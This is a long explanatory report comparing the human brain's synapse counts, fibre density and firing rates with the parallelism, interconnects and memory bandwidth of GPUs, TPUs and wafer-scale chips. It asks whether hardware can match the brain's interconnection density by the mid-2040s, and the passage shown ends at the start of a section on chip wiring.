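# Will parallel computing hardware match the interconnection density of the human brain within about twenty years?

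## What is interconnection density, and how much of it does the human brain have?

Interconnection density refers loosely to how extensively the parts of a computing system are linked to one another. The usual benchmark is the human brain, which has roughly 86 billion nerve cells. A typical nerve cell in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has several thousand direct links to others. A computer chip has billions of components that switch far faster than nerve cells, but each connects directly to only a few others. It is an open question whether parallel hardware, in which many simple units work at the same time, will reach the brain's interconnection density by the mid-2040s.

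Forecasters have mostly compared computers with brains by how much arithmetic each can do. A report on the brain's computing power from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses floating point operations per second. But a computer can calculate fast enough and still move results between its parts too slowly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, argues in *Brain performance in TEPS* that communication could well be the tighter limit, because as a computer gets larger, the links its processors need to communicate quickly must grow faster than the number of processors. In present hardware, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory already takes some 64,000 times as much energy as adding them (1.3 nanojoules against about 20 femtojoules), according to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026).

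McCaslin (2018) added up the length of the brain's fibres for AI Impacts to find out how serious an obstacle moving data would be for a machine that already had enough computing power. People who simulate brains already face this obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) names memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the amount of data that links can move per second) as the main hardware limits on simulations of mammal brains, ahead of raw processing power.

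A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals and, when they add up to enough, sends out a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond. The spike travels along the axon, a very thin fibre that branches many times. The branches meet other neurons at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another. A synapse is usually on one of the receiving neuron's dendrites, which are also branching fibres. Each synapse counts as one connection.

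In computing hardware, a transistor is an electrical switch, and a wire is a metal strip that carries a voltage from one transistor to others. A processor is a block of transistors that carries out instructions. A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and they are now the main chips used for AI.

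### Four things the phrase can mean

"Interconnection density" can refer to at least four quantities, and a system can easily be high in one and low in another. Connection count is the total number of distinct links in a system, whether physical wires or entries in a memory. Fan-out is the number of other units that one unit sends its signal to directly. Physical density is the number of physical links per square or cubic millimetre. Traffic is the number of signals that cross connections each second.

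Suppose a toy network has 100 units in a cube one millimetre on a side. Each unit has its own wires to 20 others and sends one signal a second. One engineer might copy it by putting four fast processors on a single shared wire and storing a list of which units connect to which in memory. Another might build 100 separate boxes and run 20 cables out of each.

| | Connection count | Fan-out | Physical density | Traffic |
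|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 per mm³ | 2,000 per second |
| Four processors on one shared wire | 2,000 | 3 | about 1 per mm³ | up to 1,000,000 per second |
| 100 boxes joined by cables | 2,000 | 20 | almost zero | 2,000 per second |

Both engineers can say they matched the original. The shared-wire machine has the same number of connections and could carry 500 times the traffic, with almost no wiring. The room full of boxes reproduces everything about the original except its compactness.

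Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation in which researchers at Fudan University ran all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 GPUs. They had to limit the model to an average of 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and it ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The simulation therefore matched the brain's neuron count but had too few connections and carried far less traffic. Its connections, about 50 trillion in all, were stored as entries in memory rather than built as wires.

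### Neurons

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of the brains of four men. Azevedo and colleagues turned the brains into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei with a marker for neurons, and counted samples of the mixture. They reported 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion. Until then, textbooks had given the number as 100 billion. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, dates that belief back half a century.

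Four is a small sample, though. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked back to the four individual values (about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion) and calculated that they place the average only between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and found 62 to 72 billion neurons, which puts the average for such women between 61 and 73 billion, so the two ranges barely touch. Age, sex, brain weight or an unnoticed difference in laboratory procedure could explain the gap, but Goriely finds none of these explanations convincing. Lent (2025), whose group had counted the neurons in the five women's brains, defended the standard figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.

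This dispute hardly matters for a comparison with hardware, because a 25% error in the number of neurons is negligible compared with the uncertainty about synapses.

### Synapses

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates that there are 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, or 180 to 320 trillion. Microscope sampling suggests that the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cortex, has 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, for a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁴. AI Impacts then guesses the total for the whole brain from the neocortex's share of its volume, about 80%, and of its energy use, about 44%. If synapses are proportional to volume, the whole brain has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ / 0.8, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. If they are proportional to energy use, it has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ / 0.44, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

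All the spread therefore comes from the second step. The calculation treats the cortical figure as exact, although the textbook values that AI Impacts collects for the cortex range from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴.

Electron microscopes now offer a check, because they can resolve every synapse in a small block of tissue. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues mapped a piece of cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach an epileptic focus beneath it. The team cut the piece into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, imaged each with 4-nanometre pixels, and used machine-learning software to trace the cells and mark the synapses.

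The software detected 149.9 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres. Manual checks showed that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses (those that push the receiving neuron towards firing) and 35% of the inhibitory ones (those that hold it back), and that about 3% of its detections were false. The team's corrected estimate is 152.8 million. Correcting only for these miss and false-detection rates would give closer to 180 million, so the density is roughly 145 to 170 million synapses per cubic millimetre. This is one sample from one patient. It looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it.

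Mouse cortex has more synapses per cubic millimetre than human cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, detected 524 million synapses in a block of 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres. Correcting for the roughly 4% of detections that were false and the roughly 11% of real synapses that the software missed gives about 0.6 billion per cubic millimetre. Neuroscientists usually give a higher round number for mouse cortex, about 1 billion, as Staffler, Berning and colleagues (2017) do in *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*.

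Mouse cortex is physically denser than human cortex because its neurons sit closer together, but it has only about half as many synapses per neuron. The larger part of the mouse block contained 84,035 separately traced neurons and 337 million synapses, or about 4,000 synapses per neuron. According to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, the human sample had about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, or more than 9,000 per neuron. A single number for "the density of the brain" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is stated.

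*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* bases its simulated cortex on a much higher estimate for human tissue, 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which is more than four times the low-end figure from the surgical sample. The neocortex has a volume of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, including the white matter underneath, which is made up of long fibres and has almost no synapses. If half of that volume is grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and the synapses, then 0.15 billion synapses per cubic millimetre gives about 0.75 × 10¹⁴ in the cortex, and 0.66 billion gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴. The figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ falls between them, which is only slightly reassuring given how wide the range is. With the same multipliers for the rest of the brain, the total could be anything from about 100 trillion to about 750 trillion.

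The range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses is a sensible central estimate, but the true uncertainty is wider. The estimate is weakest outside the cortex, where AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density. Researchers can do better in animals. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, combined electron microscopy of one region with genetic labels that mark synapses across the brain, but this method can't be used in humans because it requires breeding animals with labelled synapses.

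Dividing 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 86 billion neurons gives an average fan-out of about 2,100 to 3,700 outgoing connections per neuron. AI Impacts quotes 3,600 to 6,400 links per neuron, but that counts every synapse at both its sending and its receiving end, and it uses 100 billion neurons. The average is of limited use because neurons vary so much. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement), and these have only a few incoming synapses each. A Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can receive up to 200,000. Estimates for cortical neurons cluster between 7,000 and 10,000, and *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* uses the upper figure in its plans for brain-scale simulations.

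Fan-out is the number of partner cells, not synapses, and an axon sometimes makes several synapses on the same cell. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found pairs of cells joined by up to 50 synapses. Such pairs are rare, so the synapse count is a fair approximation of fan-out. Direct tracing gives numbers of the same order. Among mouse axons corrected by hand, Bae and colleagues report that the longest excitatory axon measured 18.9 millimetres and made 2,483 synapses, while inhibitory axons averaged 2,754 synapses and ranged from 99 to 14,019. These figures are minimums for any axon that extends beyond the block of tissue.

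### Fibres per square millimetre

Chip makers tend to count the wires or contact pads across a surface. For a fair comparison, we need to count the fibres that cross one square millimetre of an imaginary cut through brain tissue. We can calculate this number easily from the total length of fibre in a given volume.

Picture a cube of tissue one millimetre on a side with a flat cut through it, parallel to one face. Divide every axon into short straight pieces. A piece of length *s* millimetres that leans at an angle *θ* away from the perpendicular to the cut spans a height of *s* × |cos *θ*|. If the piece sits at a random height in the cube, its chance of meeting the cut is that same number, *s* × |cos *θ*|. When fibres run equally in all directions, cos *θ* is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so |cos *θ*| averages one half. Each piece then contributes *s*/2 crossings on average,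 and all the pieces together contribute half the total length:

crossings per unit area = ½ × length per unit volume

Staffler and colleagues report at least 4 kilometres, or 4 million millimetres, of axon per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The number of axons crossing each square millimetre, averaged over cuts in every direction, is half that length in millimetres, or about 2 million. That is one axon per half a square micrometre, with a typical distance of about 0.7 micrometres between neighbouring fibres. Cortical fibres are not perfectly random in direction, so a cut along the surface of the brain and a cut at right angles to it will give somewhat different counts.

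AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* traces the 4 kilometres to Braitenberg and Schüz, who in 1998 measured the thickness of axons and the fraction of the area they fill in electron micrographs. Dividing that fraction by the axons' average cross-sectional area gives their length per unit volume. For example, axons a third of a micrometre in diameter that fill a third of the tissue have a total length of just under 4 kilometres per cubic millimetre.

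It is uncertain how far this carries over to humans, but the spacing of synapses along an axon allows a rough estimate. Staffler and colleagues give one possible contact every 4 to 10 micrometres in mouse cortex. If human axons are similar, a cubic millimetre with 0.15 billion synapses needs 0.6 to 1.5 kilometres of axon, and one with 0.66 billion needs 2.6 to 6.6 kilometres. That would give between 0.3 million and 3.3 million crossings per square millimetre. The figure of 2 million is within that range and is based on a measurement of fibre length, but if the surgical sample is typical of human cortex, it is too high by a factor of three or more.

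White matter has far fewer fibres in the same area. Pathologists estimate its total fibre length by taking needle samples at random points, staining thin sections and looking for the dark rings of myelin, the fatty insulation around long axons. BioNumbers' *Length of myelinated nerve fibers in brain* gives a total of 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres. If white matter fills half of a 1,250-cubic-centimetre brain, each cubic millimetre of it contains about a quarter of a kilometre of fibre. Fibres running in random directions would then cross each square millimetre roughly 120,000 to 145,000 times, and a parallel bundle cut straight across would have twice as many crossings.

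The corpus callosum, the thick band that joins the two halves of the brain, provides a separate check. It contains 200 to 250 million fibres and has a cross-section of about six or seven square centimetres, which gives about 300,000 to 400,000 fibres per square millimetre. White matter thus has somewhere between 100,000 and 400,000 fibres per square millimetre, about a tenth of the mouse figure for grey matter, partly because the insulation takes up much of the room.

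### How often neurons fire

Traffic depends on how often neurons spike. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. The numbers commonly given on websites, which range up to 200 for a typical neuron, are badly off.

One reason for the discrepancy is that electrodes miss neurons that stay quiet during an experiment. Around 90% of neurons seem to be quiet enough to be missed, so recordings overstate the average firing rate by a factor of about ten. In visual cortex, experimenters have measured 3 to 4 spikes a second in cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. Dividing these rates by ten gives 0.3 to 1.8 spikes a second.

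The other way to estimate the average firing rate is from energy use. Researchers estimate how much energy the cortex has left for spikes after its upkeep and divide that by the estimated energy per spike, which gives about 0.16 spikes per second for the average cortical neuron. AI Impacts extends this to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. The cortex has 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy, so the average over the whole brain is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 spikes per second. A generous cortical rate of 1 spike per second would give a whole-brain average of 1.8.

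AI Impacts calls both lines of reasoning relatively weak, which seems right. One extrapolates to humans from recordings in cats and macaques, and the other assumes a very simple relation between energy, volume and firing rate. Their estimates agree with each other, and both are far below the physical maximum. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to recover after each spike, so it cannot fire much more than 250 to 1,000 times a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 18 to 640 trillion signals per second across the brain. The range is wide mostly because the firing rate is uncertain.

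### What connections cost, and why most are short

Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) reports that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and closer to half in infants. It is hard to say how much of the brain's energy goes to moving signals rather than processing them. AI Impacts estimates at least 10%, since spikes and maintaining neurons' resting voltage take about 40% of the brain's energy, and around 30% of the energy in a spike goes into the axon. The true share could be much higher.

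Fan-out also limits firing rate, because spikes use energy. A spike in a bare axon has to recharge the membrane along every branch, so it uses more energy the more surface the axon has. A neuron with thousands of synapses on a long, branching axon uses a lot of energy each time it fires, and a brain full of such neurons doesn't have enough energy to fire them often.

Space is the harder constraint. Suppose every synapse had a private fibre 10 centimetres long, about the length of a fibre connecting the two halves of the brain. With 2.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses and fibres a third of a micrometre thick, the wiring would fill about two cubic metres, well over a thousand times the volume of a brain. Linking every neuron to every other with such fibres would take thirty million times as much space.

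Real brains avoid this because thousands of synapses share the trunk of one axon and most of an axon's targets are nearby. AI Impacts estimates that the human brain's fibres, including dendrites, total about 850,000 kilometres in length, 80% of it local and 20% long-range.

The total is probably too low. The calculation for the cortex multiplies 16 billion human neurons by a fibre length per neuron taken from rodents, 14 millimetres at the low end. But human neurons are further apart than rodent neurons. If human grey matter had 4 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre, the cortex alone would contain around 2 million kilometres, so that density and the 14-millimetre length can't both be right for humans. Correcting the total upwards would add only local fibre, so the local share would rise above 80%.

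Long fibres take up more space per millimetre than short ones. A thin axon without myelin conducts slowly, which is tolerable over a fraction of a millimetre but a serious handicap over ten centimetres. Myelin speeds up the signal but thickens the fibre. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, by Ruthig, von der Planitz and colleagues, found that even within white matter, the fibres between neighbouring regions are thinner and have less myelin than those that go far. White matter fills about half the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI designers might borrow from biology. It uses less energy than grey matter, though, because insulated axons have few of the ion channels through which charge leaks and has to be pumped back.

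Long connections are scarce. The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, so even if each came from a different neuron, at most one or two in every hundred cortical neurons would send a fibre through it. A few long links are enough to keep the network connected. *Making BREAD* describes a "small world" layout, in which two distant neurons almost never connect directly but a signal can get from one to the other in a few steps.

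The larger the cortex, the smaller the share of its neurons that send long-range fibres. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a scaling rule in which this share is proportional to the total number of neurons raised to the power −0.16. By that rule, the share is about a third as large in a cortex with a thousand times as many neurons.

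## How parallel have graphics processors and other AI chips become?

The brain has billions of slow units working at once, whereas for decades computer designers put most of their effort into making a single processor faster. The speed of the clock that times a processor's steps rose from a few million ticks a second around 1980 to more than three billion by 2004. Smaller transistors needed less voltage, so each generation could switch faster without giving off more heat per square millimetre. In the mid-2000s voltages nearly stopped falling, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak too much current when they are off, and raising clock speeds then made chips hotter.

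Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip. The power that a chip spends on switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower clock lets it run at a lower voltage. For example, if someone divides the work between them, two processors running at half the clock speed and 80% of the voltage can do as much per second as one original processor, using only 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 times the power.

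GPU clock speeds have changed little in recent years. The *H100 white paper* lists the speeds of three successive data-centre GPUs from NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips: 1.53 billion ticks a second for the V100 (2017), 1.41 billion for the A100 (2020) and 1.78 billion for the H100 (2022). Nearly all the improvement in performance over those years came from doing more in each tick.

### How a GPU runs thousands of threads

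A thread is one run through a program's instructions on one piece of data. To brighten a picture with a million pixels, a programmer writes the instructions for one pixel, and the GPU starts a million threads.

NVIDIA (2022) describes the H100, a graphics processor with 132 multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor has 128 simple arithmetic units, called cores, and its own small memory. Threads run in groups of 32, called warps. All 32 threads carry out the same instruction at once, so they can share one set of control circuits. A multiprocessor can hold 64 warps, which is 2,048 threads, or 16 per core. Most of these threads are waiting at any given moment. A read from the GPU's main memory takes hundreds of clock ticks, and when one warp stalls, the multiprocessor switches to another whose data has arrived. The whole chip can have 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads in progress at once.

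Switching between warps hides the delay of each memory read, but it can't help if the memory delivers too little data overall.

No thread has a dedicated wire to any other. Up to 1,024 threads form a block, which runs on one multiprocessor and exchanges data through that multiprocessor's small memory. On the H100, up to 16 neighbouring blocks can also read one another's small memories directly. NVIDIA says this is about seven times faster than going through main memory, which threads that are further apart have to use.

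### Amdahl's law

Some parts of a program have to run in order, and extra processors don't speed them up. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 95 seconds of that work can be split among cores while the other 5 can't. With 95 cores, the divisible part takes 1 second and the whole program takes 6, so it runs about 17 times as fast. With 9,500 cores, a hundred times as many, it takes 5.01 seconds, which is about 20 times as fast as on one core but only 20% faster than on 95.

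The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of the work can be divided evenly among *N* processors, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

The speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of the program's work that can be divided among processors, however many processors are used. Even a program that is 99.9% divisible would run only about 940 times as fast on the H100's 16,896 cores as on one of them.

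Foresight Institute's *HEPP* applies this to AI. Many processors wouldn't help much if intelligence were strongly serial, but the brain is enormously parallel, which suggests that intelligence can be divided among them. Today's AI models support this argument because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a GPU can compute the entries of the result independently.

Language models still generate text serially, writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it, as Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Time that processors spend waiting for each other's results also counts towards the part of the work that adding processors can't speed up, and it tends to grow as processors are added. A machine with poor links between its processors therefore reaches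 Amdahl's limit sooner.

### Twenty years of growth on one chip

The GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 was the first GPU that programmers could use for general calculation in an ordinary programming language.

| NVIDIA GPU | Year | Cores | Threads in flight | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 128 | 12,288 | 0.7 billion |
| V100 | 2017 | 5,120 | 163,840 | 21.1 billion |
| A100 | 2020 | 6,912 | 221,184 | 54.2 billion |
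| H100 | 2022 | 16,896 | 270,336 | 80 billion |
| Rubin | 2026 | about 28,700 | about 459,000 | 336 billion |

NVIDIA says Rubin has 224 multiprocessors, and the table's core and thread counts are calculated as if each had as many as an H100 multiprocessor. Rubin combines two large pieces of silicon in one package, so smaller transistors account for only part of the increase. Over the twenty years, cores increased about 220-fold, threads 37-fold and transistors nearly 500-fold.

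The arithmetic capacity of these GPUs has grown faster than their core counts because, since the V100, they have also had tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture* calculates that, relative to the arithmetic units of the P100 (2016), one tensor core did 8 times as much in the V100, 20 times as much in the A100 and 60 times as much in the H100. Tensor cores also need less data for each operation, because every number they load is used in several multiplications.

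### Tensor processors and wafer-scale chips

Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, take this reuse much further. The main component of the first one, from 2015, was a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which could multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Numbers enter at the edge of the grid, and on every tick each cell does its calculation and passes its numbers to the next cell. A number fetched once from memory can therefore be used in 256 multiplications. Each cell needs wires only to its immediate neighbours, which suits matrix multiplication because the designer knows in advance where every number has to go, but would work poorly for sending signals between arbitrary cells.

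Cerebras builds its grid of cores on a nearly whole wafer, the disc of silicon that chip makers normally cut into dozens of chips. Its first wafer-scale chip, in 2019, had 400,000 cores and 1.2 trillion transistors, according to AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*. The WSE-3 Turbo of 2026 has 900,000 cores and 4 trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimetres. Some cores are bound to be faulty, and Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) explains that the chip has spare ones and routes signals around the defects.

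According to *Cerebras Systems and the Wafer-Scale Engine*, each core has its own memory and a router that passes messages across the grid, and there is no large shared cache. If every core connects to the four around it, the wafer has about 1.8 million links, and a message to a distant core has to pass through many others.

The advantage is that data rarely has to leave the silicon. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists 43.2 petabytes (43.2 million gigabytes) a second between cores and their memories, about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, and 53.5 petabytes a second between cores. But only 300 gigabytes a second can leave the wafer, less than a hundred-thousandth of what moves inside it. The wafer also has only 44 gigabytes of memory, compared with Rubin's 288. Ma and Patterson note that language models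 soon outgrew this memory and Cerebras had to add ordinary memory chips outside the wafer.

### Groups of chips and whole data centres

Large AI models need many chips, so the links between chips matter as much as those inside them. NVIDIA's *What Is NVLink?* describes the company's NVLink as a high-speed connection that typically runs over pairs of wires on a circuit board and lets processors share memory. In the H100's generation, an NVLink group had eight GPUs. NVIDIA announced a switch in 2022 that would join up to 256, but its current table lists only groups of eight for that generation. The group grew to 72 GPUs in one rack with Blackwell, the next generation, and remains at 72 with Rubin.

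The 72 GPUs are "all-to-all" only in the sense that any one can send data to any other at full speed. Each Rubin GPU's 36 links run to switch chips, which pass the data on. Even so, a 72-GPU rack contains about 5,000 copper cables, totaling about two miles. Linking every pair of GPUs directly at full speed would take 2,556 connections, and that number would grow roughly with the square of the number of GPUs.

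Google connects far more chips by linking each one directly to fewer others. Its pods, which are groups of chips joined by fast links, have grown from 256 chips in the second TPU generation to 9,600 in the TPU 8t of 2026. The 8t pod is a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces connect, so each chip has six neighbours and messages to more distant chips travel in hops from one neighbour to the next. In a smaller torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the furthest chip is halfway round in every direction, so a message needs at most 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach it (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

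Sixteen hops are acceptable in training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. They are a bigger problem when running mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks that may be on any chip. Google therefore gave the TPU 8i, its chip for running models, a different layout, called Boardfly. It joins chips tightly into groups of 32 and adds direct optical links between the groups, which cuts the longest route among 1,024 chips to seven hops. The brain's layout is loosely similar, with dense local wiring and a few long fibres as shortcuts.

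ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that each TPU 8t has 19.2 terabits a second of bandwidth within its pod and 0.4 terabits a second outside it, a 48-fold drop. The slower network can connect more than 134,000 of the chips, according to Gupta and Mugazambi.

Machines with over 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 the company xAI was building one with 200,000, named Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gives these figures, found that the number of chips in leading machines and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth reflects faster chips as well as more of them.

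Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon and Anthropic campus at New Carlisle as the largest site in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, so a site that size could run roughly 400,000 of them.

Adding chips in one place is getting harder. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that companies are spreading their largest clusters over several data centres because of a lack of power, congested networks and communication overhead. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, planned in September 2026 to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year. The company would then have nearly 1.44 million GPUs in total, though not in a single machine.

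### The memory wall

An artificial neural network stores the strength of each connection in memory as a number, called a weight. To generate one token, a GPU generally has to read every weight the model uses for that token. Memory bandwidth thus determines how fast a chip can read its stored connections, and it has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces warnings about this back to 1990, when the computer scientist John Ousterhout noted that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall and explained it with a short argument. Suppose a processor does one operation per tick, each operation needs one number, and four out of five numbers are already in fast memory on the chip. Five operations then take five ticks of arithmetic and one trip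 to main memory. Once that trip takes longer than five ticks, the processor has to wait for it, and faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the work.

Gholami and colleagues fitted trends to server hardware over about twenty years. Every two years, peak arithmetic grew 3.0-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth (between chips) 1.4-fold. Twenty years contain ten such periods, so the totals are:

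- arithmetic: 3.0¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold
- memory bandwidth: 1.6¹⁰, or about 110-fold
- interconnect bandwidth: 1.4¹⁰, or about 29-fold

For every operation it could do, hardware at the end of the period could fetch only about 1/540 as much data from memory as at the start, and send only about 1/2,000 as much to other chips.

Some of the growth in arithmetic speed probably comes from using shorter numbers, since the move to 16-bit numbers alone raised chips' peak speed more than tenfold. Ma and Patterson avoid this problem by comparing only 64-bit arithmetic. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Arithmetic speed therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 every two years and bandwidth by 1.8, which is still a clear gap but a narrower one.

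As another check, the table below gives bandwidths for NVIDIA's recent chips in gigabytes a second. The memory figures for the two oldest chips come from Techgage's *NVIDIA Launches 'Hopper' GPU Architecture, H100 Becomes New AI-focused Flagship*, the link figures up to 2024 from Alpha One Index's *AI Networking & Interconnect Specifications*, and the rest from NVIDIA.

| GPU | Year | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth to other GPUs |
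|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 732 | 160 |
| V100 | 2017 | 900 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,555 | 600 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | about 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 22,000 | 3,600 |

In ten years, memory bandwidth grew 30-fold, or 2.0 times every two years, and link bandwidth grew 22-fold, or 1.9 times every two years. Both are well above the long-run rates of 1.6 and 1.4. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic grew 190-fold, from 21 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 4,000 trillion on Rubin. That is 2.9 times every two years, close to the long-run rate of 3.0. Links therefore grew more slowly than arithmetic, but the gap was smaller than expected from Gholami and colleagues' rates.

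Nearly all of the widening in the gap between GPUs' arithmetic and data transfer speeds came before 2022. The P100 could do 29 operations on 16-bit numbers for each byte it read from memory. That ratio rose to about 330 on the H100 and has since fallen to about 180 on Rubin. The number of operations for each byte sent over links between GPUs rose from about 130 on the P100 to 1,100 on the H100 and has stayed there. The gap between arithmetic and memory has also shrunk in 64-bit arithmetic, the kind Ma and Patterson measured, although they expect it to keep growing. NVIDIA lists 34 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations a second for the H100 and 33 trillion for Rubin, which has about seven times the memory bandwidth.

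NVIDIA has put its effort into very short numbers instead. In the shortest format each chip supports, the H100 could do about 670 operations for every number it read, and Rubin can do about 800. The memory wall seems to have risen steeply until about 2022 and stayed roughly level since.

Arithmetic throughput has also outgrown memory bandwidth in Google's chips, rising 50-fold between the second and seventh TPU generations while bandwidth rose 12-fold. The TPU 8t, built for training, has slightly less memory bandwidth than its predecessor (6,528 against 7,370 gigabytes a second), while the 8i, built for running models, has more, at 8,601. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers explained in August that running models takes more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than training them does.

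The recent catch-up in bandwidth has been expensive. Ma and Patterson find that the stacked memory in AI chips cost about 35% more per unit of bandwidth in 2025 than in 2023. More bandwidth also doesn't shorten the delay before data starts to arrive. When many chips run one language model together, they exchange small messages very often, and Ma and Patterson consider the delay on each link more important than its bandwidth for such messages.

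Gholami and colleagues ran two language models of similar size on an Intel processor. BERT-Base reads a whole text at once, while GPT-2 produces one token at a time. The two need about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length because it had to fetch far more data.

*MLSYSIM* (2026) models a GPU running a language model with 8 billion weights for one user. Raising memory bandwidth by 10% cuts the time per token by 8.8%, while raising peak arithmetic speed by 10% has no effect. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the hardware has to read all of it for each token. Producing a token every 50 milliseconds therefore requires a bandwidth of 2,800 gigabytes a second. Serving many users at once reduces the bandwidth needed per user, because each weight can be read once and used for all of them.

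### Which measures have grown

These changes have increased traffic more than the other three measures of interconnection density. Each chip moves 20 to 30 times as much data as in 2016, and the largest machines have many times more chips.

The number of connections has also grown, if entries in memory count as connections. A pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips has about 2 petabytes of fast memory. At ten bytes per connection, it could store 200 trillion connections, which is within the central estimate for the human brain.

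Fan-out has grown little by comparison. The P100 had 4 links to other chips, and Rubin has 36. A TPU in a torus has 6 neighbours and a core on a Cerebras wafer has about 4, whereas an average neuron has a few thousand connections. Adding chips doesn't increase physical density, because each new chip takes up space and brings only a handful of links. Increasing density requires finer wiring within and between chips.

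## How densely can silicon chips be wired?

Chip makers first make a chip's transistors on the surface of the silicon, then build the wiring on top, one layer of metal at a time. For each layer they etch trenches in an insulator, line the trenches so that copper can't leak out, fill them with copper and polish the surface flat. The wires in one layer usually run at right angles to those in the next. Small vertical plugs of metal, called vias, join the layers. A signal from one transistor to another goes up through a few vias, travels along one or more wires and comes back down.

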